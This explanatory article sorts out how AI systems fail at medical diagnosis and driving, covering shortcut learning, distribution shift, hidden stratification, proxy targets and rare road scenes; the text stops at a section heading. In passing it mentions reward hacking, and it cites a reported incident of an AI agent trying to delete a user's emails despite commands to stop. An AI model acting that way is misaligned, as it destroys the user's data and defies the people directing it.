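# How AI systems fail at the tasks they were built for, and why it matters more in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars

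## What it means for an AI system to fail at its task

An AI system fails at its task when it does not do what its makers built and offered it to do, under the conditions they built it for. The failure can be as small as a mistranslated menu or as serious as a missed cancer. In a study from December 2026, one phone app for checking moles missed all 20 melanomas that researchers showed it, according to International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test*. On April 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, an American driverless-taxi company, slowed at a flooded road in San Antonio but drove in, and the water swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

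Both systems failed at the tasks they were built for. The mole app was meant to spot melanomas, and the robotaxi was meant to drive safely. Nobody had attacked either system or used it for an unusual purpose. Most cases are less clear, and classifying them takes a few definitions.

### Task, specification and failure

A system's *designed task* is what its makers built it to do and offered it for, under stated conditions. What they offered matters as much as what they built. Some of the apps in the skin study had names like "AI dermatologist" and promised an assessment within seconds of an upload, so their makers were offering something very close to a diagnosis, even if a disclaimer said otherwise.

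The *specification* is the statement, written or implied, of what counts as doing the task correctly. In the skin study, researchers led from Northwestern Medicine in Chicago specified that an app should flag at least 90% of the worrying lesions and clear at least 80% of the harmless ones. Much of any real specification stays unwritten, such as a taxi passenger's expectation that the car won't drive into a river.

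A *failure* is an outcome in which a system does not do the task it was designed for under the conditions it was built for. This definition is close to the one used in dependability engineering, the branch of computing that deals with how far people can justifiably trust a system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. A failure is the event in which the service a user receives departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error.

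The developers of a mole app might train it on almost no photographs of melanoma on the sole of the foot. That gap in the training data is the fault. It can lie dormant for years, until somebody photographs such a melanoma and the app computes a risk score that is far too low, which is the error. If the app then displays "low risk", it has failed, because it has given the user a wrong answer. But a second check inside the app might reject the score first, and Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the user.

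They also distinguish signaled failures from unsignaled ones. An app that replies "cannot assess this photo" has failed, but the user knows it and can go elsewhere. Murad Alam, a dermatologist and the senior author of the skin study, described an unsignaled failure when he told reporters that the greatest danger is the melanoma for which an app "confidently tells you everything is fine".

An app that misses one melanoma has failed in that case, but it can still be a good app, since no diagnostic test finds every case. Engineers use the term "dependability failure" when a system fails more often or more severely than is acceptable. Someone has to decide what is acceptable, and the answer varies by use.

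A system can meet its written specification and still do something its users cannot accept, because the specification itself can be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call the cause a specification fault. They still count the outcome as a failure because they judge a system by what it is for, not by the document that describes it. Often people recognize such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues concede that this approach can make failures "subjective and disputable". That drawback seems acceptable, because otherwise a maker could avoid any failure by writing a weak enough specification.

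### Misuse, unintended aims and bad purposes

Misuse, where a person does harm with a system that works, is one kind of AI harm that gets confused with failure at the task. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists recent additions to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. In one case, scammers reportedly cloned a daughter's voice to defraud her mother with a fake kidnapping call. The voice software seems to have worked well.

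Another case is a system that pursues an aim its developers did not intend. This can happen through reward hacking, where a system learns to score well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to track. Such a system is capable enough but uses its capability for the wrong purpose, whereas a diagnostic model that misses a tumor has no other aim. The two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. Atherton also lists an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete a user's emails despite commands to stop, and outsiders cannot easily know whether that agent had a wrong aim or had lost track of an instruction.

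A system can also work as intended for a purpose that other people object to. One entry on Atherton's list concerns fuel-pricing software that allegedly let gas stations in California coordinate higher prices. If the allegation is true, the complaint arises because the software worked.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that scholars and policymakers pay so much attention to other worries about AI that they skip the prior question of whether a system works at all. For example, auditors of AI hiring tools mostly check whether the tool selects enough people from each protected group, and rarely mention evidence that its predictions are valid. Raji and colleagues also dismissed fears of losing control of AI as extremely premature, arguing that AI has to work before it can work too well. Their point about hiring tools still holds, but their case for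 dismissing fears of losing control has weakened as AI systems have become more capable.

### A taxonomy of failures

It is hard to define what it means for a product to work. Raji and colleagues considered three existing definitions and found a problem with each. "Fit for its intended use" is inadequate when the intended use is impossible. "Lives up to the vendor's claims" lets the vendor choose claims that do not solve the buyer's problem. "Meets the expectations of everyone affected" is so broad that it includes almost every ethical complaint. So they started from known failures instead. From more than 800 cases in a repository that journalists had helped to compile, they kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the harm, and sorted them by cause into four classes.

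The first class is impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer "criminality" from a person's face. No engineering could have made it work, because there is no real connection between faces and criminality. Other tasks are impossible only in practice. Predicting crime would require accurate data on when and where crimes happen, but police forces only have records of the crimes people reported and the places officers patrolled.

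Engineering failures come from bad decisions in design, building or testing. When Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid assistance for people with developmental disabilities, its developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense, and they built the formula on the rest. Raji and colleagues also count missing safeguards as engineering failures. Nest Labs sold a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that owners could silence with a wave of the hand, then recalled it in 2014 after finding in testing that the sensor could switch the alarm off by accident. All gesture sensors make mistakes, and this alarm was dangerous because it had no safeguard to catch them.

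Some systems fail only after deployment, because conditions change, attackers interfere, or users do something the designers had not planned for. Las Vegas police, for example, used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, which greatly raised the chance of a false match. Raji and colleagues call this a failure of the product, because the designers could have built in a warning or an error message. Their judgment is contestable, since one could also call this misuse, and it treats the police rather leniently. But it does place responsibility on the people who could have prevented the problem most easily.

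The last class is communication failures, in which someone makes false claims about what a system can do. The startup ScaleFactor told investors and customers that its AI could replace accountants. According to former employees, dozens of accountants were doing most of the work by hand.

A single product can fall into several classes. When IBM tried to bring its Watson system into cancer care, fragmented American health records made parts of the task practically impossible. In one project, its developers used invented patients instead of real ones, and the system produced "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. IBM had also promised far more in its marketing than this work could support. Impossibility is seldom the problem in diagnosis and driving, since people do both every day, so the other three classes matter more there.

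### How many failures are on record

Of the 988 labelled incidents in the AI Incident Database, 253, or about one in four, are labelled "lack of capability or robustness". That is the nearest thing to a running count of failures at the task. It is the largest category at its level of classification, followed by fraud and scams with 193.

The database had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, so many entries have no label in this count. Software assigned the labels, and its accuracy is only roughly known. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. At this level of detail, the models scored just below the rate at which the two experts agreed with each other, but with only ten incidents, each one moves the score by ten percentage points. The count also excludes 105 incidents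 in a neighboring category, false or misleading information, although a chatbot that gives a wrong answer to a factual question has surely failed at its task too.

The count also does not show whether AI systems have become more reliable. MIT found that the share of incidents due to lack of capability fell between 2021 and 2025. But the share due to fraud rose over the same years, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reports. An increase in deepfakes would shrink the share of other failures even if no system had improved. Atherton also warns that clusters in the database partly reflect what its editors happened to research. Nobody records how often the same systems worked, so the count cannot be converted into a failure rate.

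### Training, testing and the four outcomes

Error rates come from testing a system on examples with known answers. Most diagnostic AI is built with machine learning, as is the part of a self-driving car that recognizes objects. Developers show a program many examples, called the *training data*, and adjust it until its outputs match the known answers. They keep further examples apart as *test data*, so that the program cannot score well by memorizing them. Every example in both sets needs a *reference answer*, which is the answer people agree to treat as true. In the skin study, the reference answers came from specialists who had examined biopsied tissue from each lesion.

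Comparing the system's output with the reference answer gives four possible outcomes. Suppose 1,000 patients take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. The *prevalence*, the share of people tested who have the disease, is then 10%. Suppose also that the system exactly meets the two targets from the skin study.

| | Disease present (100 patients) | Disease absent (900 patients) |
|---|---|---|
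| **System reports disease** | 90 true positives | 180 false positives |
| **System reports no disease** | 10 false negatives | 720 true negatives |

Suppose a system tests 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the system detects, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears, here 720 out of 900, or 80%. Only 90 of the 270 patients who test positive, one in three, have the disease, even though both rates look respectable.

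A single accuracy figure hides most of this. The system in the table correctly classifies 810 of 1,000 patients. A program that cleared everyone would correctly classify 900, but it would never find a sick person. Sensitivity alone can also mislead, because a program that flags everyone misses no sick patients. International Business Times reported that two of the ten skin apps met the sensitivity target by flagging nearly every photograph. Across all ten, sensitivity ranged from about 42% to 96% and specificity from 0% to 80%. One app met the specificity target, and none met both.

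Many systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a positive. Lowering the threshold, without changing the software, turns some false negatives into true positives and some true negatives into false positives. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's facial recognition product, on its default setting, to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues recount that Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and that at least one police client did not know the default needed changing.

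### Automated driving

An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task under set conditions. With driver assistance, the car may steer and brake, but a person is still the driver and has to watch the road. An automated system works in a loop. Sensors such as cameras and radar record the scene, software identifies what is there and predicts how it will move, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and the controls carry out the plan. An error at any stage can pass to the next.

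The four outcomes apply only partly to driving. A missed pedestrian is a false negative, and hard braking for a drifting plastic bag is a false positive. But driving has no test like a biopsy to establish the right answer. Many paths through an intersection are acceptable, and a bad one may cause no harm, so the reference answer is often a matter of judgment.

The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that the makers built the system for. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as a stopgap, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Narrowing the domain reduces failures because the cars don't drive in the weather that causes them.

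This shows a weakness in any definition of failure that depends on conditions, because a company could excuse every crash by saying the conditions were outside the domain. The best answer is that when no human is driving, staying inside the domain is part of the driving. A car that continues into conditions it cannot handle has therefore failed at its task, even if its stated domain excludes floods. Waymo reported the behavior as a defect and did not use this excuse.

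### Hard cases

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that a car with that defect "may slow but not stop" on faster roads after it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The car can therefore detect the water and still drive into it. A test of detection alone would count this as a true positive in the table of outcomes, but the car's task is to transport passengers, so the outcome that matters is what it does after detecting the water.

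The reverse case is a system that fails to report a danger because nobody asked about it. Human experts do this too. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had pasted into the scan. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) looked for the same effect in AI.

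Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases as text, pairing each of eight descriptions of a nodule with each of eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the lung and heart. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic received each case under three instructions. When asked to report everything clinically significant, the models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When asked to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned the finding in any case.

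The models generally did the assigned task well. In a later run, GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of cases but left out the life-threatening finding in 80%. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the models were told to report on the vehicle ahead and the second hazard was something like a child entering the road. They still mentioned that hazard in 58% to 97% of cases. Shin attributes the difference to such hazards being more striking than a line in a radiology report. However, these were chat models reading descriptions, so the result is weak evidence about the software inside a car.

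Shin then gave 24 of the radiology cases to three larger models. GPT-5 never mentioned the finding under the narrow instructions, though only nine pairs of answers were usable for the work-up request. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% when the prompt expressly forbade any other finding or safety warning. The omissions therefore seem to reflect differences between model families more than a limit of the technology, and newer models have since replaced all of these. An inexpensive remedy was to have a second model look for omissions. It recovered every missing finding in 24 cases and raised a false alarm on 3 of 24 clean ones.

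The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. Shin worked alone with invented cases, and the two language models judging the answers were also being tested. In the main experiment, the judges received only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. In the later run, which used full answers, the two OpenAI models still mentioned the finding only about 20% of the time, up from 8% or 9%.

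A model that is asked to work up a nodule and doesn't mention a pneumothorax on the same scan has failed, even though it did what the user asked. Shin argues that instructions narrow the attention of human observers too, and everybody still counts the gorilla as a miss. A firmer reason is that the specification includes an implied duty to report such findings. A radiologist who dictated two paragraphs on a nodule and left out a pneumothorax could not escape blame by pointing to the request form, and a model offered as a radiology assistant takes on the same duty. If the user says "report only the nodule", the model's silence follows a bad instruction, and the fault lies in the specification. A product that can detect only nodules does not fail when it leaves out a pneumothorax, but a hospital that relied on it to read whole scans would be making a serious mistake.

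Users can also misunderstand correct advice, as when a patient misreads a chatbot's advice to seek care and stays at home. Whether the chatbot has failed depends on whom its makers offered it to. Avižienis and colleagues define service as the system's behavior as its user perceives it, which allows either answer. If a company sells software to radiologists and a radiologist misreads a clear and accurate report, the mistake is the radiologist's. But an app offered to the public to help people decide whether to see a doctor has to give advice they can understand. It has failed if ordinary people regularly misread that advice, even if a doctor would find it accurate.

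## Why trained systems fail on cases they were built to handle

A machine learning system can score well on its test data and still fail on ordinary cases in the clinic or on the road.

The training data consist of inputs x, such as chest X-rays, paired with the right answers y, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. They are a sample from a distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each combination of image and diagnosis occurs at the hospitals that supplied the data. Training fits a function f that predicts y from x, making its average error on this sample as small as possible. The test data are usually a random part of the same collection. If f does well on them, its developers can expect few errors, on average, in new cases from the same distribution. They learn nothing from this result about cases from other distributions, and little about any small group of cases within the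 same one. They also don't learn how f arrives at its answers, or whether y was the right thing to predict.

### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to the task. Training lowers the average error using any feature that helps, so if something in the background of an X-ray predicts the diagnosis, the model will tend to use it.

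Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) observed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a system gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system scores 1.

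A neural network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the two-hospital test, because nearly all the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. Another network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, though most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

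To test whether the network used this information, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the internal test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut improved the test score but made the system worse at its task. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are uncertain by almost 0.1 either way, but the gap of 0.258 in the unbalanced set is far larger.

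During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained detectors on infected patients' X-rays from one source and uninfected patients' X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly in the training data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector using 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. The detector lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted with the marker.

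Simpler networks did no better. DeGrave and colleagues point out that testing at another hospital is not a complete safeguard either. A network can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray at almost any hospital, so if more men than women are infected at both hospitals, a network that relies on sex will pass both tests.

Adding data can make a network rely more on a shortcut, as pooling the two hospitals' X-rays did. Still, of the three networks that Zech and his team trained on the natural data, the pooled one had the highest AUC in Indiana, so the extra X-rays may have helped a little while inflating the test score a lot. How people collect the data seems to matter more than how much they collect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast in one public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but none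 of these in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts that the paper did not test for.

### Answering without the image

Newer medical models accept an image together with a written question, and they can use the text as a shortcut. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested six models on diagnostic quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with and without the images. GPT-5 scored 80.9% with them and 67.6% without. Some reliance on the text is reasonable, since it describes the patient and a doctor would use it too. But on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without it. Guessing would have scored 20%, and GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without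 images fell to 20%, apparently because it had been exploiting familiar combinations of question and options.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, across six benchmarks when the images were missing. They also trained a small model on only the text of a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat every leading model on the held-out test and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how well a model reads X-rays.

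*Mirage* tested models with questions about images that nobody had attached. On average, the models described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses leaned towards serious conditions such as melanoma and heart attack. A patient whose photo fails to upload could therefore still receive a confident diagnosis. Challenging the diagnosis would not expose the problem, because a model may also back down when it has the image. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a bare expression of doubt made a model abandon 62.5% of its answers when it had the real image and 51.8% when it had a blank one.

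Asadi and colleagues then tried to clean the benchmarks by dropping every question that any of three models could answer without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained, and on one microscopy benchmark GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the filter probably also selected questions that mislead the model, and the 15.4% figure exaggerates the model's weakness.

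Removing the image shows what a model can do without it, but not whether the model uses the image when it is there. To test that, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) kept each yes-or-no question the same and swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. A model that reads the image correctly should change its answer. The three best image-and-text models did so for only about half of the questions they had first answered correctly. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question.

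Larger models did not always do better. Mistral-Small-4, with 119 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), changed its answers about as often when the new X-ray had the same label as when it had the opposite one, while a medical model with only 4 billion parameters did follow the label. Anyone can download these models, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the strongest commercial ones, so the effects may be smaller today. But training still rewards a right answer however the model reaches it, and the better a model is with language, the more useful the text becomes as a shortcut.

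### Distribution shift and drift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can cause failures even when f uses no shortcut. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes three pure forms, according to which part of p(x, y) changes.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the chance of each answer given the input, stays the same. A hospital might train a model on elderly patients and use it on younger ones, in whom the same signs still indicate the same disease. More data helps here if it includes younger patients, but another million elderly patients would add very little.

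In *prevalence shift*, which Guan and colleagues call label shift, p(y), or how common each disease is, changes while each disease looks the same as before. In their example, a model is trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then used at one where 20% do. The odds of sepsis before examining a patient are 1 to 9 at the first hospital and 1 to 4 at the second, which is 2.25 times higher. Every patient's odds rise by that factor, so if the model reports a risk of 30%, the true risk at the second hospital is about 49%. The model can still rank patients as well as before while understating the risk for all of them. Prevalence also changes the share of alarms that are false. A larger model trained at the first hospital would make the same mistake. Once the second hospital knows its own prevalence, it can correct the model's estimates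 with this same calculation.

*Concept shift* is a change in p(y|x), so the same input has a different correct answer. New clinical guidelines can cause it overnight. It also happens between hospitals, as CLAI's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025) describes for dementia. A dementia code in the records of a major academic hospital may be based on brain scans and a specialist's examination, while the same code from a rushed emergency department may be based on much less. In a study of Medicare hospital claims from more than 3,000 US counties, codes for unspecified dementia appeared in over 75% of dementia hospitalizations. CLAI proposes adjusting each prediction by the quality of the patient's records, but has tested this only on synthetic records.

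Under concept shift, training on more old data can make a model worse, because it learns answers that are now wrong. Guan et al. cite a study in which models trained on older hospital records made worse predictions than models trained on recent ones.

Moving a system from one hospital to another usually combines all three kinds of change. In the pneumonia study, Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than the NIH's, and pneumonia was almost 30 times as common among them. The Mount Sinai labels also meant something different, because an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

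*Drift* is distribution shift that builds up over time in one place. Guan and his co-authors describe a test of four models that predicted deaths in hospital, using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models' performance held steady for more than a year after training, then slowly declined. Another study followed models of acute kidney injury for nine years. They continued to rank patients well by risk, but their predicted probabilities increasingly differed from the observed rates. Doctors could easily miss this, because the patients ranked highest would still be the sickest. Hospitals therefore have to keep checking a system after they install it.

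Sometimes the model changes instead of the patients. When researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart, it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that variation is probably random, because chat models can answer the same question differently on the same day. But a hospital that rents a model from a vendor may get a new version without asking for it.

### Underspecification

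A training process is *underspecified* if it can produce many different functions that score about equally well on the test data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is a distinct cause of failure. If the functions behave differently on new data, the behavior the user gets depends on chance.

One of the paper's examples is a standard model of an epidemic, where β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early data reveal only that difference. For example, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at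 the peak in the first case, and less than 5% in the second. More early data can't settle which forecast is right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

When a training process is underspecified, a sound function would score as well as an unsound one, and training may or may not find the sound one. With a shortcut like the hospital marker, by contrast, the best-scoring function has to use the marker, so every training run tends to go wrong in the same way.

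D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, using the same data and design and varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training. On the ordinary test, the copies performed almost identically. On images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data, their AUCs varied more. Two copies whose predicted probabilities had matched on all four familiar cameras disagreed on the new one. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but the extra variation was still unlikely to be chance in a statistical test that accounted for the small sample (p = 0.007).

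One study tested whether scale removes the variation between copies of a classifier by comparing 50 copies of a standard image classifier with 30 copies of a larger one that had first trained on a much bigger collection. On badly pixelated photographs, average accuracy rose from 20% to 56%, and the copies differed less from one another. On photographs with altered contrast, average accuracy rose from 9% to 46%, but the copies differed more, with the standard deviation rising from 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. On normal photographs, the copies of either classifier varied by only about 0.1 points. Scale made the classifier much more accurate on average, but a copy's accuracy on altered photographs still depended partly on chance.

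Developers can reduce underspecification with information that rules out the unsound functions. They can test for the behavior they need, on a new camera for instance, or build known facts into the training. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) takes the second approach with a model of prostate cancer risk. It looks for places where the predicted risk moves the wrong way as a measurement rises, and studies what happens when developers add clinicians' experience to the model. D'Amour's team found that such constraints need not lower ordinary test performance.

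### How far accuracy falls at a new hospital

If a system's behavior on new data depends partly on chance, its performance at a new hospital should be hard to predict from its published record. D'Amour's team saw this in genetics when they built 1,000 risk scores for eye pressure that performed almost equally well on British patients. A score's performance on that group barely predicted its performance on patients from other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

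*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026) compares internal and external results in 100 published medical imaging studies. AUC was lower on external data by a median of 0.09, for eye photographs, chest X-rays and CT scans alike. Individual results ranged from a gain of about 0.05 to a loss of 0.21. The typical internal AUC was around 0.91, so when comparing a sick patient with a healthy one, a typical system ranked the healthy patient as more likely to be sick about 9% of the time on internal data and about 18% on external data.

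The audit then tested predictions of each drop based on 13 facts that studies report, such as training set size, network type and whether the data came from several hospitals. These predictions were less accurate than guessing the average drop every time. Training set size was among the facts that did not reliably help predict the drop.

These results are somewhat suspect. The literature search reportedly returned exactly 100 papers and excluded none, which is hard to believe for such a broad search. And 100 studies are few for a prediction from 13 facts, so the attempt could have failed even if the drop were partly predictable. The size of the drop is plausible, though, because the pooled pneumonia network lost 0.12 in Indiana. A hospital that wants to know how a system will do on its own patients should test it on them.

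### Hidden stratification

A single diagnosis usually covers several different conditions. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumors, in the center of the lung and at its edge. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for data that contain such subgroups without labels for them. A system can then fail badly on one subgroup while its average performance looks excellent.

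Overall sensitivity is the average of the sensitivities within each subgroup, weighted by each subgroup's share of the cases. Suppose 1,000 patients have a cancer, and 50 of them have a rare, fast-growing form. The system finds 925 of the 950 common cancers (97.4%) but only 25 of the 50 rare ones. Its overall sensitivity is 95%, although its sensitivity for the most dangerous form is 50%. Half of the missed cancers are in the 5% of patients with the rare form. Even if the system missed every rare cancer, its overall sensitivity would fall only to 92.5%.

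Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a model that detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a widely used set of chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected how well the model did on treated patients. But a treated pneumothorax is usually harmless and an untreated one can kill, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Looking for the drain is also a shortcut that would work at almost any hospital.

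A model can perform worse on some subgroups even when it hasn't learned a shortcut. A model for detecting hip fractures had an overall sensitivity of 98.1%, but its sensitivity was 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for a less common type, in the neck of the thigh bone. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% figure is based on four misses.

More data from the same source leaves the shares w unchanged, so the average still hides the subgroup. It does supply more rare cases to learn from, which should help when rarity is the cause. But in a set of bone and joint X-rays, a model did worst on degenerative joint disease, the most common of the three subgroups studied, because the labels had marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal. A larger model would learn from the same faulty labels. Developers have to find the subgroup first, either by labeling likely subgroups in the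 test data or by looking for patterns in the errors. Software that grouped similar images separated patients with and without drains fairly well, but it did not work on the bone and joint X-rays.

### The wrong target

Sometimes the data contain no measurement of what matters, y. Developers then train the system on a substitute, or *proxy*, y′. The system becomes good at predicting y′, and its users treat the result as if it were y.

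*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that health systems used to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Programs like it affected millions of people. It predicted health care costs, on the plausible assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

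*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the program predicted costs equally well for both groups, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. Engineers would call this a specification fault, because the program did what its developers had specified but failed at the task hospitals bought it for.

Adding information can make a system less accurate when it is trained on a proxy for the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved this for a common type of model. Suppose developers already use some inputs x and consider adding another, z. If, among people with the same x, z is positively related to the proxy but negatively related to the true outcome, then adding z improves predictions of the proxy and worsens predictions of the true outcome.

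Their main example comes from criminal justice, where arrest is the proxy and crime is the true outcome. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, and if the neighborhood itself has little effect on crime, they are less likely to offend again. But they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighborhood to a model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

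Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that extra information generally still helps if the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise. Systematic differences cause the harm, and a larger model would only learn them more accurately. In the health care case, the remedy was a better target, such as the number of active chronic conditions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared the possible targets using data from only 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

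### Rare cases

A few kinds of road scene make up most driving, while a huge number of other kinds each occur very rarely. Statisticians call this pattern a *long tail*. For example, a mattress falls off a truck, or a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Each is unlikely on any given trip, but a large fleet will encounter rare scenes like these all the time.

If a kind of scene occurs with probability p per mile, the chance that it never occurs in n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). A company that has driven 10 million miles therefore has a 37% chance of never having recorded a scene that occurs, on average, once in 10 million miles. It would need to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of recording the scene at least once, and one example is rarely enough for a system to learn from.

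Rare scenes are a bigger obstacle together than any one of them is alone. In an invented example, 1,000 kinds of unusual scene each occur once per million miles, and another 100,000 kinds each occur once per billion. After 10 million miles of driving, a self-driving car company has recorded practically all of the 1,000 and about 1% of the 100,000. About once every 10,000 miles, its cars still meet a kind of scene that is missing from the data. If the company drives ten times as far, that improves only to about once every 11,000 miles. Any long tail of rare scenes gives similar diminishing returns. Real roads are harder than this example because rare conditions combine and new ones keep appearing.

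Developers can stage or simulate rare scenes, but only the ones they think of. A system that recognizes a rare scene may still respond wrongly, as Waymo's flood defect showed.

A system doesn't need to have seen every kind of scene if it can cope with unfamiliar ones, as a person who has never seen a sofa on a highway will still steer around it. Larger models do seem to cope better with scenes unlike their training data. In the comparison of image classifiers by D'Amour's team, the larger model correctly named 52% of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions and settings, against 26% for the smaller. The larger model had named 86% correctly on the standard test. Larger models therefore probably fail on fewer kinds of scenes, but they still fail on some, and more miles alone will not show a company which ones.

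## What a test can show about failure

Suppose a diagnostic system reads 1,000 test scans without a mistake. It may be perfect, or it may fail on average once in 2,000 scans and by chance made no mistakes in this test. The test can rule out only failure rates high enough to make a result with no mistakes very unlikely.

### The rule of three

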